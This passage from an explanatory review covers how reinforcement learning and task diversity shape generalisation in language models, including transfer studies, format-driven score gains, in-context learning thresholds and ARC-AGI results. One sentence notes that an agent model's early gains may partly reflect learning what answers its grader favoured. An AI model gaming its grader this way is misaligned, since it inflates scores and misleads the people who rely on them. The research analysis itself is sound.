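Contamination also affects the dispute over pass@k, since Yue and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Wang and Heckel all relied heavily on Qwen2.5. If a base model has partly memorised an answer, it is more likely to recall it at least once in 256 attempts than in a single attempt. This would raise the base model's pass@k and make reinforcement learning seem to add less than it does. Majority voting could also bring out memorised answers. Contamination is unlikely to explain all the results, however, since Yue and colleagues and Wang and Heckel found similar patterns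 with Llama models.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

To test whether reinforcement learning carries over, researchers train a model in one domain and compare its scores in other domains before and after training. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined 18 released models whose developers had disclosed the data used for reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the trained domains and fell by 3.19% in the others. The team then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming, and one on other subjects. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the other subjects carried over to both mathematics and programming.

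Cheng and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. After training on the same problems, Qwen3-14B improved on eight and Gemma 3 12B on four. The table shows some of the scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
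| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Gemma had already been through post-training and gained only 2 points on MATH500, so it may have had little new skill to carry over. Qwen gained more in planning and programming but got worse at using tools and following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions had larger side effects. It raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score from 14.3% to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% for reinforcement learning on mathematics, but lowered its IFEval score to 22.0%.

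Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found broader gains with Qwen3-4B. Training on 5,000 mathematics problems raised its score on HumanEval, the set of Python exercises, from 58.5% to 82.9%. They also trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. A reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, scored this copy's answers without seeing a reference solution. The copy scored 79.2% on MATH500, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics and 71.6% for the base model.

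The gains were similar despite the different training, which suggests that much of the improvement came from abilities the base model already had. But the kind of training still mattered on AlpacaEval 2, which compares models' answers to open-ended requests. The chat-trained copy won 61.2% of comparisons, and the mathematics-trained copy won 29.9%.

Some agent skills also carry over. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a terminal would respond to commands. The model's score on terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0. On environments it was not trained on, its score rose by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for other tools. The paper attributes these gains to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But the gains on untrained environments appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may partly have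 learned what kind of answer the grader scored highly.

Transfer often works better in one direction than the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on mathematics, programming, database queries or general questions, and calculated a statistical guarantee of performance in each of the other domains. Nine of the 12 combinations improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped most, but training on the other domains either barely improved performance in mathematics or reduced it. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found large differences between training domains, and proposed using them to decide what to train a model on next.

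### Gains that come from answer format

Large gains outside the trained domain can come simply from shorter answers. CoQA scores an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, so a correct answer scores badly if the model adds an explanation. Much of Qwen's rise from 11.8 to 53.6 may therefore come from answering more briefly.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured a similar effect on multiple-choice tests. Models trained on mathematics usually learn to put the final answer in a box, using a formatting command, and some scoring programs look for the answer there. On one question about average speed, the base model correctly answered B in plain text and the trained model put the same answer in a box, but a program that reads only boxes marked the base model wrong. On 500 school science questions, scoring with this program showed a gain of 30.6 points from reinforcement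 learning. Scoring the same responses with a program that also read plain-text answers showed a gain of 9.8 points.

Answer format accounted for 82% of the average gain across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks. Removing its effect reduced the gain from 22.5 points to 4.0. The share was 77% when language models, rather than a scoring program, read the responses. It depends heavily on the scoring program, and was 56% with one that also looks for letters in the text. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, whose base version already boxed its answers when asked, the share was only about 2%. Lyu generated new responses for this study, so the percentages do not apply directly to published scores.

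Better formatting explains little of the mathematics gain that Yin and colleagues found. In the copy trained on mathematics, reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while format errors fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. The cause of the 24-point gain on HumanEval is less clear. Supervised fine-tuning on chat conversations raised the HumanEval score by 6 points while sharply lowering mathematics scores, so part of the 24-point gain may come from learning to respond to requests in the expected way.

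### From small models to the largest ones

Nearly all these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Extrapolating from short runs is also risky. Cheng and colleagues predicted scores at step 350 from the first 200 steps, reliably for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

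Leading developers train far larger models, including those behind recent AI proofs of open mathematical problems, and generally do not release the base versions outsiders would need for a comparison. They also train on many domains at once, so lessons from single-domain experiments may not apply. Including more domains also makes it harder to find a test that the training has not covered.

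## When training on many tasks produces a general rule

Training on more tasks widens a model's coverage, and it may also teach the model to adapt. A model trained on only a few tasks can do well by memorising them. With thousands of tasks, learning one method that works for all of them may be easier than memorising each one. Researchers test this by training small models on artificial tasks and choosing exactly which tasks each model gets.

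### Two ways to predict from examples

This line of work started with a result about linear regression, which estimates how an output depends on a set of inputs. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on sequences of 16 input-output pairs. The model had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. The outputs followed a hidden rule, y = w · x plus random noise, where w and x are lists of eight numbers. Each choice of w is a separate task. The model's weights do not change during the test, so it has to infer w from the examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

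Regression is useful here because the best possible predictor is known for two situations. If w is always one of the training tasks, the best estimate is a weighted average of those tasks:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ ÷ 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error that training task wᵢ makes on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. A task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. If w can instead be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve, the best estimate is ridge regression:

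ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X and y contain the inputs and outputs in the prompt, and I is the identity matrix. No training task appears in this formula, so it works for new tasks too.

Suppose w is a single number and the model has trained on only two tasks, w = 1 and w = 4. In the prompt, an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, so the true w is 2. The squared errors add up to 5 for w = 1 and 20 for w = 4, which gives w = 1 almost all the weight. For an input of 3, the weighted average therefore predicts 3, but the correct answer is 6. Ridge regression estimates w as (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ (1² + 2² + 0.25), or 1.9, and predicts 5.7.

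The weighted average is more accurate than ridge regression on a training task. If the true w is 4 and the outputs are 4 and 8, the weighted average correctly predicts 12 for an input of 3, while ridge regression predicts 11.4. Training rewards accuracy on the training tasks, so it always favours the weighted average over the general rule.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks but kept the total amount of training at 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved like the weighted average and was accurate on the training tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and it became much better at new tasks than the weighted average.

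To find the threshold, the team trained the model on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra training moved the model towards the weighted average when there were fewer than about 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384) and towards ridge regression when there were 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, so the threshold lies between these two numbers. The model moved towards ridge regression even though the weighted average would have scored better in training. At 2¹⁵ tasks, it had already trained on each one about 4,000 times, so it had had many opportunities to memorise them.

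Coverage caused the model to adapt here, though the 32,768 training tasks were far from covering every possible task. If they had left no gaps, every new task would have closely resembled an old one, and the weighted average should also have done well on new tasks. It did significantly worse than the model, and a version that treated each training task as a small region rather than a point did worse too. The team also raised the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then 32. The number of tasks needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, but the threshold only about doubled each time, from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶.

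The threshold depends on the model as well as the tasks. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorise. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

### Whether the general rule lasts

A model trained on too few tasks can learn the general rule and then lose it. Below the threshold, the models' predictions first became closer to those of ridge regression, then less close as training continued. By then the models were getting better at the training tasks and worse at new ones, so a benchmark made from the training tasks would have shown only the improvement.

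*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both the threshold and this reversal by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In one of its three settings, the model must estimate the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a series of draws. A memorising predictor considers only the urns from training, so it becomes more complex as their number grows. A general predictor counts the colours drawn so far, which is equally simple for any number of urns. Early in training, the general predictor's simplicity outweighs its lower accuracy on the training urns. With more training, accuracy counts for more and the model can switch to memorising. A formula with three fitted constants closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training. It also predicted that the time before this switch grows more than proportionally with the number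 of tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether a model above the threshold would eventually memorise too. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformers four times as long and found no change in the threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also proposes that above some level of diversity, a model never starts to memorise. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the same regression task with kernel machines, which are simpler learning systems and easier to analyse. They found that the general rule is approximately an unfinished version of the memorising solution, which the system reaches first and loses with more training data. On this view, a model above the threshold may only need much longer to memorise its tasks. They also found that transformers memorise tasks in the way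 their theory predicts, but the theory describes kernel machines.

### New regions and new kinds of function

Raventós and colleagues drew the training and test tasks from the same bell curve. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, leaving part of the range out of training. Their regression tasks correspond to points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and they trained each model only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole. When the angle was less than about 120°, the model did well only on that part of the sphere. At larger angles, it did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°.

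In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, so these models had little left to extrapolate to. But the threshold was also around 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. Another 480 models were trained on 4 to 2,048 tasks. Those trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many similar tasks learned a rule that worked only in the training region, while those trained on many varied tasks learned one that worked everywhere.

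All these tasks have the same form, y = w · x. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on equal parts straight lines and waves to examine what happens when the form changes. Given examples from a new line or a new wave, the model recognised the kind of function and predicted well. Its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a line and a wave added together, unless one of the two dominated.

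The model also failed on waves with frequencies below 0.01 or above 5, though it handled other fairly rare frequencies. The average training frequency was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training sequences had frequencies this extreme. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the training mixture than on any fundamental ability to generalise.

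Goddard and colleagues attribute the different results to the kind of change. Their test tasks lay in a new region but followed the same form of rule, whereas Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the relationship between inputs and outputs. The studies also differed in how many examples of each kind of change the models saw in training. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained their model on a vast number of functions but only two families, so it had no practice in combining families. Training on sums of many pairs of families might have taught it to add a pair it had never seen, but they did not test this. Models can also fail when the region changes, and Goddard and colleagues cite Hill and colleagues (2025), whose transformers failed on regression tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

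### Combining familiar steps

Similar failures occur when a model writes out its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* trained models from scratch to transform strings of letters in two steps. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each step can use either operation, which gives four combinations. A model scored 100% on combinations it had trained on. A model trained on three of the combinations scored 0.01% on the fourth, although it had practised both operations.

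Even the 0.01% came from coincidences such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. The model usually wrote the intermediate step correctly and then gave the answer to a similar combination from training. A model trained on four-letter strings also got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, because it added or dropped letters to make four. Inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the question lowered scores too, but some of these changes damaged the string itself, so the model could not always have recovered the original problem.

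Further training quickly fixed the failure on new combinations, even though only about 0.015% of the data came from the missing combination. The paper takes this as evidence that the model depends on patterns in its training data. But training on three combinations of two operations is unlikely to produce a general method for combining operations. Raventós and colleagues' models memorised their tasks when trained on 64, so memorisation is unsurprising with three.

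The paper also proves that a model's test error cannot exceed its training error by more than an amount that grows with the distance between the training and test data. Because this is only an upper limit, a model may fail far from its training data but does not have to. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Goddard and colleagues' noise-free tasks near the opposite pole are at a distance of 1 from the training tasks, yet models with varied enough training solved them.

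Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give conditions under which a model should be able to combine learned steps in new ways. In their example, a model that has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German can translate from English to German by way of French. They prove that the expected error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the expected errors on the single steps, and that the constant does not grow with the number of steps. If the constant is 1, a model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time should fail at most 10% of ten-step problems.

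The proof assumes that training covered every kind of step, and that the text written so far contains everything the model needs for the next step. In experiments on strings of symbols and on GSM8K, the school word problems, models trained to work step by step could handle longer combinations and new ones. Leaving out the intermediate reasoning prevented this on the symbol tasks, and keeping track of the current state was crucial. The letter-string models may have failed because they learned each step only as part of a whole combination, not as a step they could reuse.

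Reinforcement learning produces a similar pattern. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on combined tasks still did well when the structure of the problems changed, but improved only modestly on tasks that needed new skills.

### From toy models to language models

These experiments prove that broad training can produce a general rule in a transformer, but they don't show how often this happens in large language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. For example, translating a recipe and translating a contract could count as one task or two. Without a way to measure task diversity, nobody can say whether a language model's training is above or below a threshold, and the figure of 2¹⁴ for eight-number regression doesn't help.

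The artificial tasks are also unusually uniform. One short formula solves every regression problem, so a model has nothing else to learn once it finds that formula. No single formula solves both planning a journey and repairing software. A language model could therefore have a general method for some kinds of task and memorised answers for others.

Extrapolating from the failures is no easier than extrapolating from the successes. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model could not add a line to a wave, but GPT-5.4 combined its knowledge of Python with the documentation for Brainfuck to solve problems in that language. Much larger models have trained on far more kinds of combination. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* found the same trends after fine-tuning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. This makes small size an unlikely explanation for the failures, but the fine-tuning of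 these models also covered only a narrow set of letter-string tasks.

Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to bring their experiment closer to language by turning the numbers into tokens, but the model hardly learned the task. Studying the training data of real language models avoids this problem but gives researchers much less control.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which documents had influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The exact method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see how the probability of its answer changed. That is impossible for millions of documents, so the team used an approximation:

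influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's error in predicting the document. The symbol ∇ means the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as the weights change, and H describes the curvature of the training error. Influence is high if learning from the document would change the weights in a way that makes the answer more likely. To check this measure, the team removed influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

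Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. The team ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer and examined the top 500. For factual questions, these documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%.

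A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for every slope question included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in a formula. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models reason by applying procedures from their training data rather than simply retrieving answers.

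The models might have relied on rare documents outside the 5 million sampled from the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained documents with answers to individual steps, but these documents did not rank among the most influential. However, they ignored the influence of fine-tuning data and tested only simple mathematics.

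The result fits a moderate version of the coverage account. The models could apply a procedure to new numbers, as a pupil does after learning to solve the farmer problem, but their training included many demonstrations of that procedure. Documents that helped with one kind of mathematics generally did not help with another. The study therefore provides no evidence that the models could work out a procedure that their training had not demonstrated.

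*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) changes the training data instead of tracing its influence. It trained models on abstract, rule-based data before the usual text, code or mathematics. This improved the later training, although the abstract data contained none of the knowledge in those subjects. Practice with procedures can apparently help a model learn other material, a benefit beyond covering the tasks in a test.

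### Benchmark-shaped and broader training data

If varied tasks encourage general rules, training data that closely resembles benchmarks could raise scores while leaving a model less able to adapt. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the weights of models with about 0.6 billion parameters. They trained four versions on about 1.2 trillion tokens each. Two versions had narrower data in the first half of training and the same broad data as the others in the second half.

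For each weight matrix, the team calculated a number, α, that describes the distribution of its singular values. These values measure the matrix's strength in different directions. Earlier research associates α values from 2 to 6 with well-trained networks. The table shows the percentage of matrices in this range at the end of training.

| Data in the first half | Learning rate | Matrices in range |
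|---|---|---|
| Broad | Reduced over time | 78.6 |
| Broad | Kept high | 61.2 |
| A random tenth of the data, repeated ten times | Reduced over time | 81.3 |
| Rewritten with common words and standard forms | Reduced over time | 77.2 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that models recover from repeated data, but that loss of variety leaves lasting traces. The second conclusion rests on a small difference. The version with rewritten data ended 1.4 points, or about three matrices, below the one with broad data, while the learning rate made a difference of more than 17 points. However, the rewritten data left clearer irregularities in some upper layers.

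Neither narrow dataset resembled a real benchmark, and the team did not report benchmark scores for these four versions. In a separate experiment, they removed repeated instructions from the training data of a model that handles images and text. The model improved on four of five groups of tests, even though the share of its matrices in the supposedly healthy range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%. This measure is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do.

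Zou and colleagues also compared three released models with about 4 billion parameters. AndesVL scored slightly higher than Qwen3-VL on questions about documents (96.0% against 95.3%) but far lower on mathematics problems with images (27.1% against 51.6%). Both were built from the same language model, and AndesVL's weights had changed less from it. The team acknowledges that this is only a correlation, since the models differ in many other ways.

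Experiments that measure performance directly give better evidence. When the Apple team selected pretraining documents to match ten benchmarks, scores rose on those tests but the average fell on 39 others. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated practice tasks from 373 software tools in five domains to train tool-using models, and varied the number of tasks separately from their diversity. Increasing diversity consistently improved performance on unfamiliar tasks and tools more than adding data did, even with a training set a quarter of the size.

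## Games and puzzles made to be new: the ARC-AGI tests

People who cannot inspect a model's training data can still test it on tasks designed to resemble existing ones as little as possible. Chollet designed a set of such puzzles in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, has since added two harder versions. The best models now score above 95% on all three, and researchers disagree about how much of this performance comes from training on similar tasks.

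### Grid puzzles with a hidden rule

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The same unstated rule turns every input into its output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a report from the IT services company Cognizant, gives typical rules, such as moving objects as if by gravity or removing everything except the largest structure.

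Suppose the first pair's input contains a red shape of three cells, a green one of four and a blue one of seven, and its output contains only the blue shape. In the second pair, the largest shape is again blue, and only that shape remains. The rule could be "keep the largest shape" or "keep the blue shape". In the third pair, the largest shape is green and the output keeps it, so the rule must be about size. The solver then has two attempts to produce the output for a new input.

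Every puzzle has a different rule, so knowing the answer to one does not reveal the answer to another. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles require only notions children typically acquire before the age of four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and no language or factual knowledge. Two people who tried the original private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

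ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but more complicated rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

### How models overtook the first two versions

For years, making language models larger hardly improved their scores. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Specialised systems did better. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition entry in 2024 scored 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the examples in the puzzle it has to solve.

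In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, which exist partly for that purpose. But exposure to the puzzles was not enough for a high score. They had been public since 2019, yet *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the base models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Models needed to reason about the puzzles, though they may have learned to do so by practising on many puzzles of the same kind.

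ARC-AGI-2 stayed hard for AI systems for little more than a year. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself and 54% with a harness that made it repeatedly check and revise its solutions, which raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In December 2026, the competition's winner scored 91.25% using open-source AI without internet access, according to the team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

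Two tiny systems show how much practice can contribute. Cognizant's model has 75 million parameters and trained only on ARC data, with no web text. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. Its score came from practice with such puzzles and from a design suited to grids. CompressARC, described by Chollet and colleagues, trains a new network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, using that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2. The two systems also differ in other ways, but practice evidently helps even on puzzles that were meant to make preparation useless.

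### Gemini 3 and the colour code

Chollet and colleagues suspected that the leading models had also been trained on ARC data. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model received each grid as rows of digits. ARC assigns a colour to each digit, but the prompt did not mention this code or the name ARC-AGI. Gemini still correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Matching ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right one time in 90.

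This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material. It is weaker evidence that Google trained the model on huge numbers of generated puzzles, because Gemini could have learned the code from public puzzles on the web. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether the exposure was accidental or deliberate, or measure how much it raised scores.

A weakness in the test's design gave them a second reason for suspicion. The private puzzles were similar to the public ones, so practice on generated puzzles like the public ones would cover the private set too. The Foundation concluded that private tasks must differ in kind from anything it publishes.

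### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt instructs a model to try to win the game but does not include the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner.

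Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid similarities with existing video games. To exclude games that a player could win by luck, they ran automated players that made up to a million random moves, and did not allow any level after the first that these players could beat.

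The games also had to differ from one another. The designers asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions have 300 and 500 lines, and one program of 400 lines or fewer can solve both games, the games are probably too similar. This test applies Chollet's idea that program length can measure how much of a task is new. But it compares ARC's games only with each other, so it cannot rule out that a laboratory has generated similar games for training.

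The Foundation published only 25 of the games. It uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the developers' systems. It reserves a further 55 fully private games for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so practice on the public games is less useful preparation than it was in the earlier versions. ARC Prize (2026) mentions a competition entrant who found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the score on the hidden ones.

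About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt per game and no instructions. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

ARC Prize's description of the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans does not mean that a typical person can complete every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, 145 (42%) of which succeeded. All ten players completed the easiest game, but only two of 14 completed another, bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the benchmark's scoring rules.

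### How the score measures efficiency

A player could win some games by trying everything, so ARC-AGI-3 scores how few actions a model needs compared with people:

level score = min(1.15, human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If that median is 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, instead of the 10% it would score without the square. This example comes from the paper, but in an official test the model would score nothing for that level, because ARC Prize stops a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, which here is 50.

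Later levels count for more. The weight of each level is its number:

game score = Σ(level number × level score) ÷ Σ(level numbers)

Suppose a game has five levels, and a model matches human efficiency on the first three but fails the fourth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 40%. A separate cap limits the score for completing those three levels to 40%, however few actions the model uses. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

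ARC Prize changed how it scores ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original version, in which the second-best player set the human baseline and a level score could not exceed 100%. One lucky choice by that player could set an unreasonably high standard, so ARC Prize switched to the median. It also raised the limit for a level to 115%, so that a very efficient level can make up for a slightly inefficient one. The formula in the paper squares 1.15, which would make the limit about 132%. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they do not explain the later gains.

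The score does not count how much a model thinks between moves. It also compares models with people who earned a bonus for completing games rather than for using few actions. A person who presses keys quickly to see what happens may use many actions in little time, whereas a model can reason at length before each one.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, all four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%. Under the revised rules, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better that spring. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 of their replays and reasoning traces to find out why.

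The models often noticed what a key did without working out how that helped them win. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout and wasted actions on that theory. The coverage account predicts this kind of failure, since the models relied on familiar games instead of learning the new one.

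A model could win a level with a wrong account of the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to complete despite this mistake. The next level required matching and pushing shapes, but the model kept to its theory and never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, as the blogger Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's methods for managing memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's methods and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

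By December, several models were close to the maximum score. The table combines ARC Prize's results with standard-harness scores from Faisal's (2026) news report, *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapter is a harness that uses the memory features of the model's provider.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
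| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Not every recent model can play these games. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4% on the same tests. Skill at the grid puzzles evidently does not guarantee skill at the games. The gap between the two models on ARC-AGI-3 could reflect a better ability to explore, more practice on games, or a more suitable harness.

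### What the harness contributes

Astra's two scores differ because it could retain more information in one test than in the other. OpenAI had investigated this problem that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action, the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

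OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", which summarises a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about one sixth as much output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings because OpenAI had not developed them for the benchmark and offered them to all users of its API. He objected only to harnesses that were made for the test or contained knowledge of its format.

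The effect of memory on Astra's score is clearest when ARC Prize varies how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. With the standard harness, its score depended heavily on reasoning effort, perhaps because it had to reconstruct so much each turn. It scored higher with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept.

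The adapter supplies no rules or strategies for the games, so the model still has to work them out. It lets the model build on what it has already learned, which people can do without help. The 62.7% score also measures whether a model can choose what to write down before it loses the rest of its reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard harness gives a fairer comparison between providers.

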